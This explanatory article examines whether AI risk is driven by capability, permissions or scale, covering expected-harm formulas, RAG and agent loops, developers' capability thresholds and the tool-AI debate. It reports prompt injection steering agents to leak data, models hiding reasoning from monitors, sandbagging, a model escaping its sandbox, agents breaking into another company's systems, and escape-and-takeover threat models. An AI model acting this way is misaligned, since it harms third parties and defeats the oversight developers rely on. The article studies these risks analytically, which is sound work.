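# How an AI system's capability bears on its risk, and how retrieval tools differ from agents

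## What capability, permissions and risk mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems range from programs that rank web pages to programs that write software, operate a computer and spend their users' money. They can cause harm when a criminal uses one to plan a crime, a reader acts on a wrong answer, or a system deletes files that its owner wanted to keep. Researchers, developers and governments disagree about why some systems are more dangerous than others, so they test and restrict different things.

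Some people judge an AI system's risk by its capability, because the more a system can do, the more harm it can do or help with. Others judge it by the system's power to act, because an answer on a screen does nothing until somebody uses it, while a system with access to a bank account can do damage by itself. A third group considers use and scale, and worries about ordinary products because so many people rely on them. These groups judge the same product differently. For example, a question-answering tool that runs on a very strong model worries the first group a lot but the second only a little.

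Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same words. All sides can accept this definition, but they disagree about what drives the probability and the severity. Their disagreement is hard to follow without a few terms.

### Terms

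A *model* is a program that turns an input into an output, and most models today learn to do this from data. A *system* is one or more models combined with the other parts needed to make a usable product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot, which a developer makes by combining a model with content filters and a user interface. The same model can be used in many products, so the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, treats a model with different tools or safeguards as several versions of one model. A model's test scores are not enough to judge a product's risk, because they leave out whatever the developer added to the model.

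A *general-purpose model* can do many kinds of task. A *narrow system* does one kind, such as playing chess or planning routes.

*Capability* is the most a system can do on a task when testers give it good instructions, suitable tools and enough computing time. Developers measure it with sets of test tasks, and some commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level, called a capability threshold. Scores can understate capability if testers write poor prompts, or if the model performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

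*Propensity* is what a system tends to do, not what it can do. A model that could write a convincing lie but almost never does has the capability without the propensity. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the tendency to hallucinate (to present false information as fact) as an example of a propensity in its guide to the European code. Bengio and colleagues define *misalignment* as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

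*Permissions* are the data, tools, accounts and networks that a system can reach, and what it may do with them. Reading a calendar is one permission and deleting entries from it is another. The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* tells developers to assess the risk of granting an AI system permissions on other systems, and to grant only those its function requires. Security engineers call this second rule least privilege. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts it first among ten principles for managing AI agents.

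*Autonomy* is how far a system proceeds without a person approving its steps, and researchers grade it in levels. It differs from permissions. An assistant that can make payments but waits for a person to approve each one has wide permissions and little autonomy. *Safeguards* are measures meant to prevent a capability from causing harm, such as training a model to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use, and limiting who can access it.

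Writers use these terms differently, and "capability" causes the most confusion. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, counts executing code and altering an agent's permissions as capabilities. Its argument that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier is therefore largely about what this section calls permissions. The Commission's chapter lists abilities separately from access. Its list of capabilities includes the ability to use tools and to operate autonomously, while its list of "affordances" and other circumstances includes access to tools and the level of human oversight. For example, a model may be able to use a web browser even if its developer hasn't given it access to one.

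### Expected harm as a product

The legal definition of risk has two parts. Splitting the probability into steps, and counting how often people use the system, gives a simple model:

expected harm per year = N × p × c × f × S

- N is the number of uses in a year.
- p is the chance that a use involves a harmful request or an error.
- c is the chance that the system would carry the request or error through if nothing intervened.
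- f is the chance that people and safeguards fail to stop it.
- S is the average severity of the harms that get through, in money, injuries or whatever unit suits the case.

As an invented example, suppose a document assistant answers a million questions a year. One use in a thousand goes wrong at the start (p = 0.001), the system carries half of those errors through (c = 0.5), and readers miss one in ten of the rest (f = 0.1). This causes 50 harms a year, which cost £10,000 at £200 each. A payment agent with the same p and c has only ten thousand uses a year, but nobody reviews most of its actions, so f is 0.8. It causes 4 harms, which cost £20,000 at £5,000 each. The agent therefore causes twice the loss with a hundredth of the uses. If its owners start reviewing payments and f falls to 0.4, its annual loss falls to £10,000, the same as the assistant's.

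The capability camp treats c as decisive because a system that cannot do the harmful thing has a c near zero, which makes the whole product near zero whatever the other factors are. Capability also affects S, since a stronger system can complete more serious jobs.

The power-to-act camp considers f the decisive factor. When a system only displays text, a person has to read it and can decide not to act on it. Permissions and autonomy remove that check. Permissions also limit the direct damage, because a system cannot empty an account that it cannot reach. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety and security of agents, compares the effects of the same attack, *prompt injection*, on systems with different permissions. The attacker hides instructions in material that a system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. The attack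 may make a chatbot produce misleading text, but it can make an agent with tools run unauthorised code or send private data to the attacker.

The use-and-scale camp looks at how widely a system is used (N). A fault that hurts one user in a million hardly matters in a laboratory tool with fifty users, but it is serious in a product that answers a billion questions a week.

European law makes capability a necessary condition for systemic risk but also considers other factors. Under the AI Act, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models and its effects can spread at scale. The Commission's chapter includes "capability-dependent" and "reach-dependent" among the characteristics that contribute to such a risk, and lists tool access, human oversight and the number of users as possible sources.

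The product is a way to keep track of the factors, and one of its limits is that they don't change independently. A more capable system makes fewer mistakes, which lowers p, and completes more of what people ask, which raises c. It also attracts more users, which raises N. It may also raise f. Bengio and colleagues warn that users come to trust wrong outputs because the system presents them fluently and confidently. We therefore cannot tell from multiplication alone whether capability makes a system more dangerous, since the same improvement raises some factors and lowers others.

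An average also hides the form the harm takes. A million losses of £1 and a single loss of £1 million count equally, though few people would consider them equally bad if the single loss were a death or a ruined hospital. The Commission's chapter addresses this by listing speed, cascading effects and irreversibility as separate characteristics of a risk.

Finally, the formula includes harm that would have happened anyway. Somebody who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot might otherwise have found it in a library. *Uplift* is how much a system raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with a stated baseline such as web search. Researchers measure it by giving one group the AI system and another group only the baseline, then comparing how the groups perform.

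### How search engines, RAG systems and agents work

A search engine starts with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. From these copies the engine builds an index, which, like the index of a book, lists the pages that contain each word. When a person types a query, the engine looks up its words and scores the pages listed under them. BM25, a classic scoring rule, raises a page's score each time a query word occurs, but each repeat adds less than the one before. It gives rare words more weight than common ones, and it corrects for length so that long pages do not rank higher merely because they contain more words. Web search engines also use other signals, such as links from other pages. The engine returns a ranked list, and the user opens pages, reads them and decides what to believe. Bengio and colleagues give ranking web results as their first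 example of narrow AI.

*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) hands some of that reading to a language model. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, set out the standard form. A retriever R takes a question q and fetches the k most relevant documents from a collection, D = {d₁, …, dₖ}. The software then joins an instruction i, the documents and the question into one long piece of text, and the language model G writes a response from it:

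r = G(i, D, q)

Without retrieval, the formula becomes r = G(i′, q), where i′ is a different instruction, and the model has to answer from what it learned in training. An and colleagues used BM25 as R and English Wikipedia as the collection, which they split into 20,464,398 paragraphs. R fetched five of these for each question. R can also be a "dense" retriever, which represents texts as lists of numbers and looks for documents whose numbers are close to the question's, so a document can match without sharing any words with the question.

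The instruction commonly either tells the model to use only the documents or lets it use its own knowledge as well. Either way, it is just a sentence in the input. G still contains everything it learned in training, and nothing in the formula prevents that material from reaching r.

In basic RAG, the software searches once and the model answers once. In a *search agent*, the language model writes the queries, reads the results, and may search again before it answers, but it still only retrieves information and writes text.

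As the power-to-act camp uses the term, an *agent* also has tools that change things. Qi and colleagues describe its work as a loop of five stages: perceive, plan, act, reflect and learn. For example, an agent's owner might ask it to pay the plumber.

1. It observes. The software passes the model the request and the contents of the inbox, where there is an invoice.
2. It plans. The model writes out steps: check the amount against the quotation, find the account number, pay, file the invoice.
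3. It acts. The model produces a line of text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, here a payment of £180 to a certain account. Ordinary software around the model, the *scaffolding*, reads that line and makes the payment.
4. It checks. The bank's reply goes back into the model's input, and the model judges whether the step worked and what to do next.

The loop then starts again from the new situation. Learning, the remaining stage in Qi and colleagues' account, means updating the agent's memory or the model itself for later tasks. They offer the loop as a way to locate risks, and real agents need not have five separate parts.

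Permissions apply at the acting stage, where the scaffolding enforces them. The model only produces text, and the scaffolding determines whether that text results in a payment. An engineer can quickly remove the payment tool without changing the model's capability.

Definitions of "agent" often combine several properties. Casper and colleagues define an agent as an AI that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks under uncertainty, and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. This definition includes a capability, a permission and a degree of autonomy, so a finding about "agents" may depend on any of the three.

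Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no definition. They treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that raise it, particularly in combination:

- *Underspecification*: how far the system can accomplish a goal without its operators or designers specifying how.
- *Directness of impact*: how far its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
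- *Goal-directedness*: how far it acts as if somebody had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- *Long-term planning*: how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers, follows the bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and its user no longer chooses which papers are relevant. It scores higher on underspecification even though its only outside effect is the document it writes. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy, which corresponds most closely to directness of impact in their scheme. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them,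 and Chan and colleagues count them as autonomous without agency.

### Five reference systems

Five imaginary but ordinary systems will serve as fixed points for the comparisons that follow. The table places each of them on two scales.

| System | Capability | Permissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine showing links | Low: narrow, ranks pages | Very few: reads public pages, changes nothing |
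| Assistant answering from a fixed company document collection | Medium to high, depending on the model inside | Few: reads internal files, changes nothing |
| Chatbot with web search | High: a current general-purpose model | Few: sends queries and reads pages that anyone may have written |
| Personal agent with access to email and payments | Medium to high, depending on the model inside | Many: reads and sends mail, spends money |
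| Frontier model running code for hours inside a laboratory | Highest | Many inside the laboratory's test environment, few or none outside it |

"Frontier" means among the most advanced at the time. The test environment in the last row is a *sandbox*, a set of restrictions on internet access, files and the like that limits what a system can directly affect. The entry for that row is correct only while those restrictions work.

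The company assistant and the personal agent show most clearly that capability and permissions can vary independently. Suppose the company buys the strongest available model for its assistant, while the personal agent runs on a small, cheap model that fits on a phone. The assistant can then solve problems that most of its readers can't, but it cannot send email. The agent can pay invoices even though it makes mistakes reading them. Putting the same model into both products would test the power-to-act view, because only their permissions would differ. Upgrading the agent's model while keeping its accounts the same would test the capability view.

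Neither scale measures how many people use a product. The search engine ranks lowest on both but may well have more users than the other four products combined, so the use-and-scale camp needs N as a separate figure.

Capability and permissions are sometimes linked. Tools raise capability as well as permissions. For example, a model with a calculator gets more sums right than the same model without one. A system that is good enough at breaking into computers can also gain permissions that nobody gave it.

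## The view that risk rises with capability

People who hold this view accept that permissions and use matter, but they think capability drives both. Companies give more work and more access to systems that perform well, so the most capable systems tend to end up with the most power to act. Capability also sets the upper limit on how much damage a system can do once something has gone wrong. On this view, the first thing to find out about an AI system is what it can do at its best, and the strictest rules should apply to the most capable models, even those that only answer questions.

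### Three reasons to expect more danger from misalignment

*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* is a blog post by one author at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation. The author separates three mechanisms because each may begin at a different level of capability.

**Serious misalignment becomes more likely and harder to detect.** The author is concerned with "egregious" misalignment, in which a system strategically deceives its developers and works against them. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can read this "chain of thought" for signs of a plan. Models also do some reasoning in their internal numbers, which nobody can easily read. The more a model can work out this way, the more it could plan without leaving a readable record, and the harder it would be for its developer to notice the problem and train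 it away.

The author also expects future capability gains to come from riskier methods. One is reinforcement learning on long tasks, which rewards a model for its results and can teach it to achieve them in ways nobody wanted. Another is "neuralese" recurrence, in which a model passes its intermediate reasoning forward as numbers instead of words.

Some evidence supports the part about detection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports tests done before release, ranks Mythos 5.1 among the best models the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. When Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, it found no long-running deception. That result is less reassuring than it would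 be for a weaker model, because a model that is better at hiding deception would leave less evidence of it.

**More capable systems get more use and more permissions.** The Redwood author thinks people keep today's systems out of high-stakes work mostly because the systems aren't good enough at it. People also limit what the systems can reach and check their output where a mistake would be serious. Once systems are good enough, companies will probably run them in huge numbers with wide access and no supervision, because doing so will be very productive.

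When Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. They now browse the web, run code and operate computers. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) quotes a software developer who left that model alone overnight with a job across six code repositories, which it worked on for more than 18 hours.

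The power-to-act camp can also claim this mechanism, since the harm depends on permissions, but the two camps disagree about which cause matters more. The capability camp points out that nobody gives a system access to a bank account if it can't read an invoice, so the permissions follow from the capability. The power-to-act camp can answer that the owner still chooses which permissions to grant. The mechanism is therefore a prediction that companies under commercial pressure will grant broader permissions as their models improve. It would fail if they kept permissions narrow.

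**More capable systems can do more damage if they go wrong.** A misaligned system that stays where its developer put it might slowly weaken the company's computer security or spoil its safety research without anyone noticing, and both take skill. Escaping the developer's control, for instance by running unsupervised copies of itself, takes more. Taking over the world would be harder still, because the system would have to outcompete humanity after its escape, even if the developer were completely reckless. A weak system with terrible aims could cause trouble but could not take over the world.

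The author expects serious misalignment to become plausible (more than 5% likely) well before the total danger becomes large, because the danger also depends on the system's capabilities and access. The author is less sure of this order if models keep reasoning in text that people can read, since misalignment might then become plausible only when capabilities and access are already very high.

### One author's estimates

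The post gives rough numbers for three levels of capability, each defined by how much the systems speed up AI research and development.

| Effect on AI research and development | Risk with no dedicated countermeasures |
| --- | --- |
| Three times as fast | As bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover |
| Ten times as fast | As bad as a 5% chance |
| Fully automated, with people adding little | As bad as a 25% chance |

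In these statements, "as bad as" compares total badness, not the probability of a takeover. The author means that a person who could swap all the misalignment risks of such systems for a 0.25% chance of takeover would find the two equally bad. The total can include harms smaller than a takeover. For example, if sabotage of safety research were one eighth as bad as a takeover, a 2% chance of it would account for the whole 0.25%.

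The numbers are for a developer that makes no special effort against hidden misalignment but still does things it wants for other reasons that also help with safety. They are not forecasts for a company that monitors and restricts its models. The author calls them very uncertain and sensitive to the exact properties of the systems. They do not come from an experiment, and another researcher could reasonably give figures several times higher or lower.

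How steeply these estimates rise is more informative about the view than their size. Going from three times to ten times as fast raises the risk twentyfold, because all three mechanisms strengthen together. A reader who doubts one of these mechanisms should expect the risk to rise less steeply.

### More help for malicious users

A capable model can be dangerous even without aims of its own, because a person may ask it for help with a crime. A weak model can repeat what is in a textbook, while a stronger one can find the mistake in the person's plan, adapt the method to their equipment, and help them through every step.

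Anthropic asks specialists in biological and chemical defence to rate this help from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model adds nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means using it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers rare insights that only a world-leading expert would have. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, and no expert in these exercises has yet given any model a 4. These scores are opinions about the model's advice, and measuring how much the advice improves a person's work requires a controlled trial.

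Anthropic uses a safeguard that assumes capability contributes to risk, since it works by sending risky requests to a less capable model. When the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes affected harmless requests. The company handles most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 in the same way.

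### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Developers apply the view by setting capability thresholds as "if-then" commitments. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer must add safeguards, such as filters against misuse or better protection against theft of the model. Developers therefore do not have to put heavy safeguards on weaker models. The commitments also make a company decide what it will do before it has a finished product that it wants to sell.

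OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2, and for risks from AI autonomy.

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra shows how a threshold works when a model reaches it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

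- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. In further testing after that, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the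 underlying computer.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated Astra the company's first Critical model. Its safeguards had to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and the second requirement applied inside OpenAI during development. This follows from the capability view, since a model that can break into well-defended systems is a hazard before it has any customers. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the added safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

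Anthropic's biological thresholds separate help with known weapons from help with new ones. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons, so that a well-funded team could do everything from design to release without recruiting one.

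To assess whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-1, Anthropic gave it two long tasks in planning how to acquire a dangerous virus. It scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. On a virology test with images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic assumes as a precaution that the model has crossed CB-1, though it does not claim that these results prove it. The company thinks its safeguards make the remaining risk low.

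Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 because the model has few new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement, and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of these weaknesses. Anthropic still gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards that it had applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A company may therefore add safeguards on suspicion, before a model has crossed the threshold.

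### How a company decides that a model has crossed

The CB-2 decision depends heavily on judgement. MCNAIR's independent review of the public evidence raised Anthropic's dependence on evaluations that need a lot of human work. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model that followed Mythos 5.1, the blogger thezvi agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but asked what higher score would have changed Anthropic's mind. This is a serious problem, because if nobody can name the result that would trigger the safeguards, people can dismiss each modest improvement as too small to matter, and many of them together may add up to a dangerous model.

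Even a threshold with a number can be hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The company clarified in April 2026 that this means progress in what AI systems can do, not its researchers' productivity. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, examined whether Opus 5.5 was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic but did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold.

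According to thezvi, METR later estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The estimate was for an unreleased model roughly as capable as Mythos 5.2. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 itself had not met the policy's threshold, and thezvi objected that nobody could be confident of this when the interval included 2. Anthropic then stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, because the policy also counts expected acceleration. The estimate of 1.88 is below the lowest level in the Redwood author's table, although the two measures of research speed may not match exactly.

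### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Tests of dangerous ability are slow, and they need a finished model. Lawmakers wanted something they could check earlier, and chose *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For most language models a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × W × T

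W is the number of adjustable values in the model, known as weights or parameters, and T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Predicting a token takes about two operations per weight, and correcting the weights afterwards takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

This invented model would just exceed the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the line. (Other parts of the Act regulate AI by what people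 use it for.)

Training compute is a reasonable first estimate of a model's capability because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, and a model cannot lower the figure by performing badly on purpose. But compute measures an input to training, and the relationship between that input and capability keeps changing.

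Better training methods produce the same ability with less computation. If they halved the computation needed every year, training a model with the invented model's ability would require only 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations after three years. That is well below the threshold, but the model would be just as dangerous. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. Anthropic restricts what some customers can do with Opus 5.5 partly to prevent others from copying its abilities this way. The AI Act accounts for some of this by letting the Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

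Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when answering. Current models can put more computation into a problem by writing more steps of reasoning, and developers can increase this amount after training. A model that works for 18 hours can do things it could not do in a minute, but its training compute is the same. A legal threshold based on training compute therefore misses some of the capability that users get.

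A single capability score also doesn't show what a model is good at. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi reports that this model scored 162.1 on Anthropic's index of general capability, slightly above Claude Fable 5's 161. Yet Opus 5 was worse at combining software flaws into an attack than Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, partly because Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* notes that Opus 5 had fairly relaxed restrictions for this reason, while Opus 5.5 got the stricter protections of Fable 5.1 because its cyber and biology abilities were comparable to those of Mythos 5.1. The capability view therefore works best when applied to specific dangerous abilities. Training compute is useful for deciding which models to test, but how those models are treated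 should depend on the test results.

### One model sold with different safeguards

The main objection to this view is that a model capable of causing harm may not be inclined to, and may not cause any. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but additional safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. A third product, Claude Security, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code for weaknesses and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews.

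The three products are equally capable but not equally risky, so capability alone does not determine risk. If they were equally risky, Anthropic would have no reason to separate them. In the expected-harm formula, Fable 5.1 has many users, but its strong safeguards lower *f*, the chance that a harmful request gets through. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and relies on vetting to lower *p*, the chance that a user makes a harmful request. Releasing Mythos 5.1 to the public with those looser safeguards would raise the risk without changing the model.

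Propensity also varies between models of similar ability. In tests without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A more capable model can also behave better than a weaker one. OpenAI set traps that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol fell for these traps in 56% of tests, while the more capable Astra never did.

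Anthropic's risk assessments consider more than capability. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists separate claims about whether its models can act covertly, whether they are misaligned, and whether the company would limit the harm. In August 2026 the company raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It changed the rating because of this evidence about behaviour, without any new capability threshold.

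The capability camp has a good reply, which is that capability sets the ceiling on harm when safeguards fail. Suppose that safeguards fail with probability q in a given year. Let h be the harm while they work, and H the harm the model could do without them:

expected harm = (1 − q) × h + q × H

If h = 1 and H = 1,000, in any unit of harm, and q = 1%, the expected harm is about 11. If a new model could do twenty times as much damage, so that H = 20,000, and nothing else changes, the expected harm rises to about 201. To bring it back to 11, the developer would need stronger safeguards that cut the chance of failure by a factor of twenty, from 1% to 0.05%.

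Safeguards do fail, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted eleven months. With the filters off, the help a contractor could get depended more on what the models knew and were willing to say. Theft of the weights would be worse, because Anthropic's filters are separate from them. A thief who copied the file behind Fable 5.1 would have the abilities of Mythos 5.1 and could run the model without the filters.

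Permissions also limit risk, but a sandbox has to withstand the model inside it. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity. Access limits are therefore less effective against a model that is good at breaking them, which is the capability camp's best argument against relying on permissions alone.

The reply establishes less than the camp sometimes claims. A higher ceiling raises the expected harm unless q falls enough to offset it. A developer that improved its safeguards faster than its models would make the models safer even as they became more capable. We can infer from a model's capability how good its safeguards need to be, but we need other evidence to know whether they are that good.

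### What happens when the safeguards aren't ready

If-then thresholds are supposed to keep safeguards ahead of capability, so they depend on what a company does when its safeguards fall behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

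Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors. A reasonable argument for such a condition is that a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead, which could increase the total risk.

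The change still weakens the threshold as a safety measure. A company is most likely to fall behind on safeguards when competition is close, which is also when the new condition releases it from the promise. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Outsiders can't plan around that freedom as they could around a promise to pause.

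Companies can also change the thresholds. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its definition of the CB-2 threshold to match the danger it had in mind more closely. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new wording covers only a model's ability to replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help create a novel weapon. A company may have good reasons to correct a poor definition, but a model could then fall below a threshold it would have crossed under the old wording.

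Developers still hold models back. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI linked its stronger precautions to signs that Astra might be Critical and to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept a large training run on hold until 28 August. The incident happened before OpenAI had designated any model as Critical, and it did not involve Astra.

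## The view that risk comes from the power to act

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were good at attacking software, but they also had tools to run programs and send commands to other computers. People who hold the power-to-act view pay more attention to those tools than to the skill. Without tools, the same models could only have described an attack. Supporters of this view accept that a more capable system can do more damage, but they would reduce the risk mainly by limiting what systems may do without a person involved.

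Some people who hold this view go further and argue that developers could build even very advanced AI without goals or any means of acting. This proposal, called *tool AI*, and most of the objections to it predate today's language models.

### Google Maps as a pattern for advanced AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute. The Institute was a nonprofit that hoped to build a "Friendly" AI, meaning one whose goals are good for humanity. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints this part of the critique, which develops an idea that Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) discussed.

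Google Maps is far better than a person at planning routes. It scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, and the user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky points out that Maps is not trying to maximise anything by its actions, so it has no reason to trick anybody. It may still rank the wrong route first by mistake, if it misinterprets a question.

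He describes a tool and an agent as two programs with the same first step.

| | Tool | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | Calculate which action A would maximise a quantity P, given the data D | The same calculation |
| Step 2 | Show the user A, its likely effects and the other good options | Carry out A |

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose which version of step 2 to write. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all existing software. He therefore expected that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work, could also run as a tool. He thought such a tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, because people could inspect each plan before anybody acted on it.

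Karnofsky also answered two objections in advance. The first was that a planner needs to gather information, which is a way of acting. He replied that a tool would treat its data as fixed, and if it needed more, it would display a proposal for collecting it. The second was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He accepted that they might, but thought the remedy would then be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

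In the expected-harm formula, *f* is the chance that nothing stops a harmful output. Karnofsky's version of step 2 lowers *f* only if the person reviewing the plan can tell whether it is harmful.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He began with step 1. Karnofsky had sketched a program that goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each and reports the action with the highest score. No computer can do this for a hard problem, and even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A planner has to use shortcuts, and these affect which plans it finds.

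Yudkowsky uses the Rubik's Cube as an example. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They had to invent new methods because nobody can find such solutions by intuition. A planner that does better than humanity on hard problems would similarly have to do original research and write its own programs. It would be much more complicated than a route finder, and its designers would have less idea of what it might propose.

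This point still holds, but it shows only that a very capable planner could produce a plan with harmful features that nobody asked for, not that it would carry the plan out. A person still has a chance to reject the plan.

Yudkowsky then argued that people often can't judge a plan they don't understand. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. Similarly, a planner might recommend a DNA sequence that it predicts will make a cancer-curing protein, but no expert could confirm by reading the sequence that the protein would fold as predicted. After a dozen such answers, users would be taking the planner's recommendations on faith.

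This is his best point, and it applies directly to current models. How much it matters depends on how easily a person can check the answer. A 20-move solution to a Rubik's Cube is hard to find, but anybody can test it on a real cube. A cancer treatment needs years of trials, and reviewers may miss a flaw in a long computer program. Keeping a person in charge therefore protects us most when answers are easy to check and mistakes are reversible, as with driving directions. The comparison with Maps becomes less useful as the plans get harder to check.

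Yudkowsky argued that the obvious remedy, requiring plans that people can understand, makes the reader's beliefs part of what the program optimises. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that they will certainly die soon, and the person ends their life in despair. The answer scores perfectly because the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

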